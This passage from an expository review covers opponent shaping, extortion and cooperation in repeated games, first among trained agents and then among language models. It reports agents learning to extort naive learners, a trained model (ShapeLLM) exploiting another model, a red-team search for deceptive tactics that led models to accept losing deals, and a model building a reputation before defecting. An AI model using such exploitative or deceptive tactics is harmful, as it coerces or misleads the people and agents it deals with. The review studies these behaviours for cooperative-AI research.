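M-FOS could exploit LOLA too, averaging −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. Foerster and colleagues had warned that a wider search for strategies might find a way to exploit LOLA, though their second-order agent had failed to. But Lu and colleagues got these scores with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the best of many candidates. A more standard training method produced near-equal scores of −1.03 and −1.02.

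In chicken, the outcome depended on who committed first. When M-FOS had to start from a random strategy, LOLA was already driving straight after its first update, and M-FOS swerved, averaging −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When M-FOS could also choose its opening strategy, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA −1.5.

Two M-FOS agents that train only against each other are in much the same position as two naive learners, but in the larger game. Lu and colleagues therefore first paired each agent with naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. After this training, two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01, and most agents had learned something like tit-for-tat.

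Two later methods also treat the series of games as one long game. Shaper (Khan and colleagues, 2024) uses a single network that retains its observations from all the games, so it no longer needs access to the opponent's strategy. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) introduces COALA-PG, which corrects how the agent credits later effects to its earlier moves.

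The correction matters because learning programs usually update on a batch of games. Suppose Y plays 100 games at once and then changes his strategy based on their average. One move by X affects only one of the games Y learns from, but Y's new strategy applies to all of the next 100. An algorithm that traces a move's effects only within the same game misses 99% of X's influence through Y's learning, so it gives too much weight to the immediate gain from defecting.

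### How mutual extortion can lead to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues also wanted to explain why selfish agents that try to shape each other's learning ever cooperate. They used memory-one strategies and calculated expected scores exactly, so that chance could not affect the results.

A learning-aware agent that trained against naive learners became an extortioner, even if it began by always defecting. When two such extortioners then trained against each other, both became cooperative. This is consistent with the earlier result that two extortioners hold each other to the mutual-defection score, because that result is about fixed strategies and these agents were still learning.

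Suppose X and Y both demand χ = 3 and are stuck in mutual defection. If X starts cooperating occasionally, the players' combined score rises, and Y's strategy leaves X with a quarter of the increase. X therefore learns to cooperate more, and Y learns the same from X's strategy. As each gives in to the other's demand, both demands disappear, because an extortioner can never cooperate after mutual defection.

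Meulemans and colleagues ran 32 simulations of a group that contained both naive and learning-aware agents, in which every agent trained against all the others, and cooperation emerged. A group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. In the mixed group, an agent that always defects can do better by extorting the naive learners, so universal defection is no longer an equilibrium. Once agents have learned to extort, playing each other pushes them towards cooperation. Without naive learners, no agent's play changes quickly enough for the others to learn that rewarding cooperation produces more of it.

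### Looking too far ahead

LOLA agents seem to be an exception, since they cooperate without any naive learners around. Meulemans and colleagues attribute this to each LOLA agent imagining a naive learner. When X predicts Y's next step, she imagines a naive learner who starts from Y's actual strategy. If she looks only a few steps ahead, this imagined learner still plays much like the real Y, so her calculation includes both the benefit of shaping a learner and the disadvantage of facing another shaper.

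Researchers varied how many learning steps each agent predicted in an improved version of LOLA. The two agents cooperated when they predicted few steps and scored badly when they predicted many. Because the agents might have scored badly by learning to defect, the researchers took a strategy trained with 20 steps of look-ahead, fixed it, and trained a new naive learner against it. The strategy extorted the learner. The two original agents had scored badly because each was trying to extort the other.

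An agent that looks 20 steps ahead is in effect planning for a Y who has already given in, so it has no reason to respond to Y while he is still holding out. Agents with long look-ahead did better when the researchers added back an ordinary learning term based on how Y currently plays.

More foresight made these agents worse off only because they mispredicted their opponents. X's predictions left out Y's attempts to shape X. As in a war of attrition, both players lost points while waiting for a concession that neither would make.

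### Larger networks and a larger game

Meulemans and colleagues repeated the experiment with recurrent neural networks, which can base each move on a long record of play. Although nobody told the agents whether an opponent was naive or learning-aware, those trained with COALA-PG extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other. When the researchers trained the same kind of network with M-FOS's rule, the whole group defected. The original M-FOS agents had avoided this by learning from exact scores instead of batches of sampled games.

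A larger test used a two-player game called CleanUp-lite. The players pick apples, which grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Either player can clean the river, but both benefit equally when one does. A player can also "zap" the other to freeze it for a while.

In this game, COALA-PG agents got naive players to do more of the cleaning and less of the zapping. The naive players still earned more than they did against agents trained with other methods, because there were more apples. When COALA-PG agents that had trained in a mixed group played each other, they shared the cleaning more evenly than the other agents did.

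The evidence from CleanUp-lite is thinner, with five training runs for each method. Naive players would also have learned too slowly from scratch, so the researchers had to handle them differently than in the prisoner's dilemma. Still, the results show that mutual shaping can work when cooperation takes a sequence of actions.

### Cooperation without special machinery

All these methods build in some distinction between the agent that shapes and the learner it shapes. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed this distinction in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained sequence models, networks that predict what comes next from everything so far, by ordinary reinforcement learning. Each agent played half its 100-round games against another learning agent and half against a memory-one player with random probabilities. The agents could tell what kind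 of opponent they faced only from how it played.

Weis and colleagues trained agents that learned to cooperate. They tried two training methods and ran each experiment 10 times. In the first, a standard method, each agent treats the others as part of its surroundings. In the second, the agent predicts how the game would continue after each possible move and favours moves that lead to higher scores.

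The agents defected against each other instead if they were told at the start of a game who their opponent was, including a memory-one player's exact probabilities, or if they trained only against another learning agent.

Weis and colleagues attribute the cooperation to their agents learning at two speeds. Training slowly changes the network itself, but the network can also adapt to its opponent within a single game. This faster adaptation, called in-context learning, makes the agent behave like a naive learner for the length of a game. The researchers tested this explanation in three stages.

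They first trained an agent only against random memory-one players. It learned to work out during a game how its opponent was playing and to move towards the best reply. This was necessary because only some random players reward cooperation enough to make it worthwhile.

They then froze this agent's network, so that it could adapt within a game but not from one game to the next, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one. The frozen agent kept looking for its best reply, and the new agent played so that the best reply was to cooperate on unfair terms.

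Finally, they trained two of these extortioners against each other. Within each game, each pressured the other into cooperating more. Training then reinforced this behaviour from game to game until both were cooperating.

When the agents trained in the mixed pool, all of this happened at once. The random players gave them a reason to keep adapting, their adaptability made them open to extortion, and mutual extortion turned into cooperation. This also explains why the agents did worse when they knew who they were playing. An agent that can recognise another learner from the start doesn't need to adapt to it and can defect, so the other agent gains nothing by pressuring it.

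The three stages support this account well, since each produced the predicted result. The test without the mixed pool is harder to interpret. It removed the random players from training, but for one type of agent it also removed an earlier phase of learning from games between such players. Either change might have caused those agents to defect.

Another concern is that the games have a fixed length, so players can reason backward from the last round. Weis and colleagues say that their small networks treat 100 rounds much like an endless game. A more capable network might learn to count the rounds and defect near the end.

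### Shapers that trained separately

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked several of these methods before entering them in a tournament. LOLA and M-FOS scored nearly the same in the prisoner's dilemma as in their original papers. Shaper fell slightly short of the team's standard. Two other shaping methods, LOQA and Advantage Alignment, failed most or all of the checks.

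Lee and colleagues had mixed results with COALA-PG, which they had to reconstruct from the paper because no code was released. Their version learned to exploit naive learners even faster than the original did. But it did not reproduce the cooperation between learning-aware agents in a mixed group, the result that matters most here. The reconstruction may be at fault, and the calculations with exact scores don't depend on it. Still, until somebody reproduces the result for neural networks, it rests on one team's work. The paper by Weis and colleagues is not an independent check because it shares several authors with the original, including Meulemans.

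The tournament also paired agents that had trained separately. It used the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each pair played 50 matches of 20 rounds. M-FOS, Shaper and the COALA-PG reconstruction had all trained to shape naive learners.

| Pair | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and a naive learner | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| Shaper and a naive learner | 3.53 | 1.57 |
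| COALA-PG and a naive learner | 2.02 | 1.93 |
| M-FOS and Shaper | 1.42 | 1.35 |
| M-FOS and COALA-PG | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| Shaper and COALA-PG | 1.34 | 1.36 |

When two of these agents met, both scored close to 1, the score for mutual defection. In chicken, M-FOS and Shaper nearly always crashed, averaging 0.06 and 0.26, whereas two players who swerve get 3 each.

This doesn't contradict Meulemans and colleagues' finding that two extortioners can learn to cooperate. Their agents kept training against each other, whereas the tournament agents could respond during the 50 matches only in ways they had already learned. M-FOS agents trained on Lu and colleagues' schedule, first against naive learners and later against other M-FOS agents, averaged 2.99 against each other. So the cooperation seems to come from training with other shapers, not from the ability to shape.

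Lee and colleagues' method, DUOS, searches for a learning rule instead of a strategy. A network takes what happened in each match as input and outputs the change in the agent's probabilities for the next. DUOS averaged 3.96 against a naive learner, which averaged 0.90, and 2.93 against copies of itself. It had the highest overall score in the prisoner's dilemma, although it scored less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings.

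To check that DUOS was shaping the naive learner, Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final strategy from the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14% of rounds, compared with 93% by the end when DUOS kept changing its strategy. So DUOS got its high score by changing its demands as the learner changed, rather than by using a fixed extortionate strategy like Press and Dyson's.

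DUOS's cooperation with copies of itself is weaker evidence about selfish agents. When two copies met during training, Lee and colleagues gave each the average of both scores, so neither could gain by taking points from the other. This removes most of the dilemma.

### Whether this is negotiation

LOLA agents partly meet Press and Dyson's definition of a player with a theory of mind. LOLA's formula assumes that the opponent has a strategy and will change it in response to the agent's play, but it doesn't allow for an opponent who thinks the same about the agent. Weis and colleagues' agents have no such formula, and if they represent their opponents at all, they do so only because training made that useful.

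None of these agents proposes a division or promises anything. A strategy can serve as an offer, as X's does when Press and Dyson compare the game to an ultimatum, but there Y gets better terms by refusing a bad offer. Here the agents reach equal terms because both give way. Giving way is safe only with a partner that does the same. For example, Weis and colleagues' frozen agent adapted to its opponent in every game, and its opponent learned to exploit this while the frozen agent had no way to refuse.

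The terms also depend on which other players were in the training pool. Two agents that cooperate after training partly with random players would have defected if they had trained only with each other, even though the game and payoffs are the same. People's expectations also come from past opponents, but two people can talk about the current deal. Researchers have since extended shaping to language models, which can also talk, with a method called ShapeLLM.

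Equal terms are easy to reach in the prisoner's dilemma because the players are in identical positions and put the same pressure on each other. Stastny and colleagues' concert game had several ways to cooperate, and LOLA agents from different training runs often chose different concerts. An agent that learns more slowly may also have an advantage. A naive learner gets the worse deal when it adapts quickly to a shaper that changes only over many games. Two learning-aware agents that learn at different speeds might end up with a split between that deal and an equal one.

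Full cooperation can still be unfair. Suppose, as before, that X's payoffs are doubled. For X, this has the same effect as taking larger learning steps and doesn't change her preferences between outcomes. If mutual extortion still leads the two agents to full cooperation, X will gain twice as much as Y. Selfish learners don't compare their scores, so neither agent's objective includes a term for unfairness to Y.

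## Language models as players in repeated games

A language model is a program trained to continue text, and it can play a game it was never trained to play. The experimenter describes the rules, the payoffs and the earlier rounds in words, asks for the next move, and adds the model's answer to the record. The model's training text usually includes a great deal about games and fairness, so it starts out very differently from the small networks researchers train from scratch.

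A model may correctly predict what its opponent will do but not use the prediction. Or it may use the prediction but treat the opponent as fixed, as a naive learner does. It behaves like Press and Dyson's player with a theory of mind only if it chooses its moves partly for their effect on what the opponent does later.

### Correct predictions that a model did not use

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, two of its predecessors, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all of which are now old. The models played 1,224 ten-round games against each other and themselves, choosing between two moves in each round. The researchers divided each player's score by the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its interests. GPT-4 reached 0.99 in games where both players want the same outcome, 0.87 in games like the prisoner's dilemma, and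 0.80 in games that favour one player.

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a program that defected once and then always cooperated. Each of GPT-4's defections after that earned 10 points instead of 8, because the program went on cooperating whatever GPT-4 did, so they weren't necessarily vindictive. When the researchers told GPT-4 beforehand how the program would play, it defected from the start. When they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it went back to cooperating after the defection.

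GPT-4 made a clearer error in the Battle of the Sexes, a version of the concert game. Two players each choose football or ballet, and each has a different favourite. If they choose the same one, the player who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. Otherwise, neither gets any. GPT-4's partner was a program that alternated between the two, as people often do. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so their choices matched in only five of the ten rounds and it earned 50 points. It would have earned 85 if it had alternated in step with the program.

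Akata and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next choice. It predicted the alternation correctly from round 5, or from round 3 when it was only observing two other players, but it didn't act on these predictions. When the researchers asked for a prediction before every move, GPT-4 began to alternate in round 5, which would raise its total to about 71 points.

GPT-4 was probably not insisting on its favourite option as a strategy. Bully also insists on its favourite, and this can work because a partner who adapts will give in. But this partner never adapted, and GPT-4 stopped insisting as soon as someone asked it for a prediction.

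The prediction step also helped when GPT-4 played with people. In an experiment with 195 participants, those who played with GPT-4 when it used this step coordinated more often in the Battle of the Sexes and scored higher. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but the participants' scores didn't.

### Mistaking tit-for-tat for a permanent defector

Newer "reasoning" models write out their thoughts before they answer, so they may predict the opponent without being asked to. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) tracks this reasoning in a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The model played 50 prisoner's dilemmas of 30 rounds against each of five fixed programs. The prompt showed only the last ten rounds and did not name the game or give its length. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning after each sentence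 and asked which kind of opponent it faced and what it would do.

The model's belief about its opponent tended to change before its choice of move did. Against a program that always cooperated, it usually identified the opponent by the middle of the game and defected from then on. It had much more trouble identifying tit-for-tat, and finished almost half of those rounds with the wrong belief. In 94.6% of the rounds it got wrong, it had reached the right answer earlier in the same reasoning and then abandoned it.

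As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a permanent defector. More thought could not always have corrected this, because the two opponents' records are identical after ten rounds of mutual defection. The model could have told them apart by cooperating. With the usual payoffs and ten rounds left, cooperating twice loses 2 points against a permanent defector, compared with continuing to defect, and gains 17 against tit-for-tat if mutual cooperation follows. This is worthwhile if the chance that the opponent is playing tit-for-tat is above about 11%. A player who considers how the opponent would respond has a reason to try it. The model instead grew more confident as the game went on, whether it was right or wrong.

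A model can score well without understanding its opponent. Against a program that moved at random, one model identified the opponent only 26% of the time, but it gave the best move, defection, an average probability of 87%. It tended to defect when unsure, which happened to be correct here.

### Cooperation in the last round

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models differed greatly in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, which had the usual payoffs and an announced ending. The human figures below come from earlier experiments, and the first is for games played only once.

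| Player | Cooperation overall | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 56% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | below 2.7% |
| People | about 37% | 10–20% |

The last round is informative because cooperating then cannot influence the opponent. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten, which is how a player would act if it cooperated only to keep the other side cooperating. Affonso compares this to building a reputation and then taking advantage of it. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated at the end, so it must have had some other reason, such as habit, or it may not have taken the ending into account.

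Gemini's pattern is the best sign in these games of a model choosing moves based on how the opponent will respond later, but a model could also have learned the rule "defect in the last round" from textbooks. The evidence would be more convincing if cooperation rose and fell with its future benefits. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier evidence that models cooperated often, but that their cooperation barely changed with the chance of another round or the reward for cooperating. GPT-4 didn't respond to the chance of another round in Akata and colleagues' tests either.

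Written reasoning seems to make models more selfish. Li and Shirado (2025) compared reasoning and ordinary models in six economic games and found that the reasoning models cooperated less and did less to punish those who broke cooperative norms. Groups with more reasoning models earned less in repeated games.

One also cannot infer a new model's behaviour from its predecessor's. In Affonso's data, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. Affonso overstates the effect when he says a firm replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would face 33 times as many defections. The rates he reports imply that defection would rise from 49.7% to 93.7%, which is less than double.

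### Training one model to shape another

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained a language model to influence what another learns. Their method, ShapeLLM, adapts shaping algorithms that treat a series of games as one long game. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, and answered with a single letter each round.

Each game lasted 20 rounds. The opponent, a naive learner, updated its network after every game, while the shaper updated only after five games, to raise its total payoff across all five. The shaper saw the last round's moves and a running count of the four outcomes across the five games, so it could detect changes in the opponent's play. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs differed slightly from the usual ones.

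| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Shaper cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Shaper defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The researchers trained each pairing at least five times from different random starting points, then had the trained players play 100 games. For the last row of the next table, they doubled the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation to 6 and changed nothing else.

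| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, extra reward for shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects gets at least 1 point a round. The opponent ended with only 0.10 points a round because it cooperated while the shaper defected in about 97% of rounds. A fixed extortionate strategy could not have held a learner to such a low score, and with these payoffs it would have averaged less than 3.67 points a round.

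The shaper got past this limit by changing its behaviour during training. It first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to zero. The opponent was a naive learner, so it never compared its score with what constant defection would have earned. By the last stage, the opponent was also cooperating so regularly that it probably had few defections of its own to learn from.

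The final scores come from games played after training had stopped, so they reflect a habit the opponent could no longer unlearn. If it had continued learning against a shaper that kept defecting, it would presumably have started to defect too.

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper's extra information alone explained its success. They gave one of two naive learners a running count of the outcomes within each game, and both still averaged 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. The shaper also succeeded against opponents that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, but it had to reward the less cooperative ones for longer before it could exploit them.

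When two naive learners played chicken, one always ended up driving straight while the other swerved, and chance decided which. The shaper made sure its opponent swerved. In matching pennies, one player wins when the two coins match and the other wins when they differ, so a player who tosses a fair coin cannot lose on average. The shaper still won almost every round, which means the opponent's choices had become predictable.

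The same method helped both players when their interests were compatible. In the stag hunt, nine in ten pairs of naive learners ended up hunting hares, but when one player was a shaper, both hunted stags. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the extra reward gave the shaper a reason to stop at mutual cooperation, and the opponent's average reward rose from 1 to 2.86.

These experiments show that a language model can learn to choose moves for their effect on another model's learning. They provide little evidence about models without this training. The shaper wrote out no reasoning and may have had no explicit idea of an opponent. It also never faced another shaper, so the experiments included nothing like two players each waiting for the other to give in.

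### Ordinary training makes models greedy

Reinforcement learning can remove the cooperative habits that language models start with, even when nobody trains them to influence each other. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of open models through repeated play, rewarding each model only for its own score. The pairs ended up playing greedily in all three games.

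In one game, two players divide hats, books and balls. When they ask for more of an item than there is, each gets a share in proportion to its request. Suppose there are ten hats, worth 10 points each to X and 1 to Y, and ten books, worth 1 to X and 10 to Y. If X asks only for the hats and Y only for the books, each gets 100 points. If both ask for everything, each gets 55. If X asks only for the hats and Y asks for everything, X gets 50 and Y gets 105. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, although its rules don't make that obvious.

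Another game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Two players divide coins whose value to each depends on a private hand of rock-paper-scissors. They exchange messages before proposing a split. To give the coins to the player who values them more, they have to be able to believe each other.

Greedy agents from this training could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model run with little reasoning. Piche and colleagues then tried Advantage Alignment, a shaping method. When an agent has recently done better than expected, the method reinforces moves that help the other player. When the agent has done worse than expected, it reinforces moves that hurt the other player. The agent thus learns to return good treatment and punish bad treatment. The method needs the other player's results only during training.

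Agents trained this way earned more together than ordinary learners and stopped cooperating with greedy opponents. When the researchers froze one and trained an ordinary learner against it, the learner moved towards cooperation instead of finding a way to exploit it. The frozen agent could therefore both teach its opponent and refuse bad terms. Advantage Alignment did badly in Lee and colleagues' checks of shaping methods, so a replication with language models would be useful.

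### Equal splits, and failures to refuse

Models often play ultimatum games much as people do. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites several studies in which models rejected low offers unless the experimenter told them to maximise their own gain. In Affonso's experiments, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50% of the sum, close to the human average, while OpenAI's newest models offered less.

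He also tested a demand game, in which two players each name a share and usually get nothing if the shares add up to more than the whole. Models playing each other demanded between 32% and 51% on average. Demands in this range should rarely add up to more than the whole, but two players who each ask for 32% leave over a third of it unclaimed. Models that cooperated a lot in the prisoner's dilemma didn't demand less than the others.

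A model that gets equal terms from an ordinary opponent may still do badly against one that looks for its weaknesses. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, tested this in a bargaining game with several rounds of offers and messages. Two players divided 100 points, and each had a private cost of 30 if they reached a deal, which left 40 points of profit to share. A search program tried many sets of instructions for the opponent and kept those that earned the opponent the most against a particular model.

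The table gives the opponent's average profit over 20 games before and after the search. It also gives the model's highest possible average, since the two players' profits add up to 40 if they agree and 0 if they don't.

| Model | Opponent's profit before | Opponent's profit after | Model's profit after, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 |
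| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | 0.9 |

Before the search, all six models were close to an equal split. Afterwards, five lost points on average, although each could have had 0 by walking away. GPT-OSS-120B accepted about 5 of the 100 points with a cost of 30. It could have rejected such offers just by comparing them with its cost, without understanding its opponent. GPT-5.2's result is the least certain, because its games varied widely.

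The opponents used deception as well as hard bargaining, so this isn't extortion in Press and Dyson's sense, where player X relies only on her moves. But the models had the same weakness as a player who never refuses. The researchers then turned the lost games into short rules for the model's instructions, and most of the previously successful tactics failed. Such rules are less likely to withstand an opponent that knows them and searches for new tactics.

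### Familiar games and changes of wording

The prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game are among the most written-about games in the social sciences, so a model playing them may be repeating text from its training data. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that inducing sadness or disgust in models made most of them reject more ultimatum offers, as it does in people. The paper suggests that the models may have learned this from published accounts of the human experiments.

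Researchers try to avoid this by disguising the game. Piche and colleagues removed the name and called the moves A and B, and Affonso used random labels. A model might still recognise the game from its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Less familiar games, such as dividing hats and books or bargaining with private costs, are therefore better tests.

Garcia Segura and colleagues made their opponents more or less cooperative just by changing the letters that stood for the two moves. In the game of chicken, a naive learner with extra information averaged 2.60 to its opponent's 1.38, but 1.00 to 3.00 when the opponent's moves had different letters. The shaper won with either set of letters.

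*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports similar problems in four models. Their cooperation and payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma changed with how the prompt described the model's assigned character, introduced the game and presented the earlier rounds. Some findings depend less on the prompt. GPT-4 remained unforgiving when Akata and colleagues changed the labels, the order of the options and the cover story, with only two exceptions among the versions that changed labels and currency.

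A model may also misunderstand the rules. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) criticises earlier studies for rarely checking whether models understood them and for using only a few rounds. It tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 against opponents that defected at different rates. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the games lasted 100 rounds, and Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave occasional defections, while Llama 3 exploited any opponent that didn't always cooperate.

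None of these experiments paired a current model with a χ = 3 extortioner and varied whether the extortioner could lower its demand. The test proposed earlier for people would suit models well, because an experimenter can replay the same thirty rounds many times and change one fact about the opponent. The experimenter could withhold that fact and let the model learn it from earlier games with the same opponent, to make sure the model isn't just reacting to a sentence in the prompt.

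## What the findings mean for cooperative AI

Cooperative AI is research on how AI can help people and machines improve their joint welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) divides the field into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments others can rely on, and building institutions, from informal norms to courts.

Theory of mind is a form of understanding, which Dafoe and colleagues define broadly enough to apply even to a program that has merely adapted to its opponent by trial and error. They think reaching a cooperative arrangement usually takes more understanding than keeping one. Two players stuck in mutual defection have to imagine an arrangement they have never tried, or stumble on it, whereas two who already cooperate know from experience that it works.

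Understanding each other doesn't always help players cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, each player gains by defecting however well they know each other, so they need a binding commitment to cooperate. In a game of chicken, a player who hears that the other means to drive straight can pretend not to have heard.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the possible failures by what the agents want. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. They list extortion as a form of conflict. They add that developers test today's systems in isolation, although these systems will soon interact.

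### The same forecast serves agreement and extortion

Predicting an opponent's resistance more accurately makes a player more generous to a stubborn opponent and harsher to one who will soon give in. In a game of 100 rounds, if X predicts that Y would refuse her χ = 3 demand for sixty rounds, she does best to offer equal terms at once, but if she predicts only two rounds of refusal, she does best to hold out.

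In ShapeLLM, for example, the same training method produced one shaper that led both players to cooperate in the stag hunt and another that exploited its opponent in the prisoner's dilemma.

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with communication and commitment. A player who learns to recognise honest messages also learns what makes a lie convincing, and a device that makes promises credible also makes threats credible. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of an online course, explains that agents need to be able to punish to uphold social norms, but can also use punishment to coerce others. An agent that could not punish would be safer to deal with, but would have no defence against an extortioner.

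Part of the case for developing these abilities anyway is Dafoe and colleagues' hypothesis that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to make people better off. Cooperation, by definition, benefits those who take part. Gains in coercive skill should largely cancel out if everyone makes them, as when two chess players both train. And in biological and human history, large cooperative groups seem to have done better than small parasitic ones.

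The chess comparison is the weakest part of Dafoe and colleagues' argument. It requires both sides to improve, but learning-aware agents exploited naive learners when only one side could shape the other. Even between equals, the skills did not simply cancel. When Lee and colleagues paired M-FOS with Shaper, the two ended up close to mutual defection. Dafoe and colleagues do say that their argument works best for coercion that only moves wealth from one agent to another, but a standoff destroys wealth. For destructive threats they rely on deterrence, and their only example is nuclear weapons, where deterrence could still fail.

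Another argument is that others will develop these abilities anyway. One newcomer to the field, writing in *Cooperative AI*, still considers them dangerous but says that people outside the field are developing them, so researchers should study them and encourage the beneficial uses. This is a better argument for studying the abilities than for improving them.

The Cooperative AI Foundation has adopted a similar policy, which it calls differential progress. It wants to support research that advances abilities that raise welfare in many settings, relative to abilities that also help an agent deceive or disempower others. Dafoe and colleagues suggest some candidates. Non-binding messages may favour cooperation, because a listener can ignore them if listening doesn't help. But the listener has to recognise when to ignore them. In Wang and colleagues' bargaining game, the models could ignore deceptive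 messages and walk away, but five of the six still lost points on average. Training in mixed populations is another candidate, though agents that learned to cooperate with each other through such training continued to extort naive learners.

### Ability, disposition and the owner's interest

The Cooperative AI Foundation asks researchers to distinguish what an agent can do from what it tends to do. GPT-4 could predict that its partner would alternate between football and ballet, but it didn't use the prediction until someone asked for it. An agent may also be able to extort others but never do so. A test of forecasting skill would not distinguish that agent from one that does extort, and a few friendly games between equals might not either.

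A machine that is well disposed towards its owner can still fail to cooperate with other people's machines. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the problem of getting a machine to serve its owner from the problem of getting several owners to cooperate. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) analyses both problems together, in a setting where several people each delegate to a machine and the machines then deal with one another. Either problem can arise because the machines have the wrong aims or lack skill.

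Suppose X's owner tells her to earn as many points as possible and Y is a naive learner. If X uses the χ = 3 strategy instead of always cooperating, she earns more, but the two players' total falls from 6 points a round to 5.64. If Y's owner then replaces him with an extortioner, the total falls to 2. Every agent has served its owner faithfully, which is why Hammond and colleagues warn that alignment with each owner won't prevent conflict between owners whose interests differ.

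The joint interest of two agents isn't always the public interest. If X and Y set prices for rival shops, mutual cooperation means both keep their prices high, so their customers pay more.

### Commitments that the other side can check

A player can escape the one-shot prisoner's dilemma by making a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other player does. Programs that read each other's code can make such promises. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* describes the simplest such program, which cooperates if the other player's program is identical and defects otherwise. If X submits it, Y gets 3 by submitting the same program and at most 1 by submitting anything else. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for both players to submit this program, and they cooperate even though they play only once.

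This version is fragile, since one extra space makes two instructions count as different. A program could instead predict what the other will do, but the other may be trying to predict it too. Y also has to know that the code he reads is the code that will run. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that the other side can verify afterwards.

Even perfect verification doesn't determine how players divide the gains from cooperation. In the repeated game, X could submit a program that cooperates in every second round as long as Y always cooperates, and defects forever if Y ever defects. Y would still do better by accepting these terms than by refusing them. The folk theorem also applies to programs that read each other, so they can sustain almost any division of the gains.

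Verification also solves the extortioner's main problem, because X can now let Y read her code to prove that she won't change her strategy.

Checking what another agent has committed to also takes time. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between AI systems, gives an example of a commitment race that both sides lose. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can see that the other has done the same. The responses Hammond and colleagues list include limiting agents' power to commit and keeping people involved in the decision. Both would slow the race but also make it harder for an agent to bind itself to a promise.

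### Mediators and outside enforcement

A trusted third party can replace code-reading. Suppose a mediator offers to play a single prisoner's dilemma for anyone who asks. It cooperates for both players if both ask, and defects for a player who asks alone. X then never does worse by asking than by defecting herself. She gets 3 instead of 1 if Y has also asked, and the same payoff if Y hasn't.

Courts do something similar when they enforce contracts, and Dafoe and colleagues note that automated contracts could work without a central authority. But somebody has to be able to enforce the deal. A court can usually do this for two firms, but two rival states may not have any authority that both accept.

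The mediator also needs instructions on which deal to carry out. Equal scores are the obvious choice in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. For the ten hours on the shared machine, the mediator would have to choose between the Nash solution and equal gains, and players who disagree about fairness would also disagree about its instructions.

Outside enforcement can strengthen threats too, for example if X pays someone to hold her to χ = 3. Dafoe and colleagues therefore ask whether commitments that need everyone's consent favour cooperation more than those a player can make alone. A court that enforced only contracts signed by both players would ignore X's pledge, but it would still enforce an unfair contract that Y signed to avoid a standoff, or an agreement between two shops to keep prices high.

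### Making conflict less costly without changing the bargain

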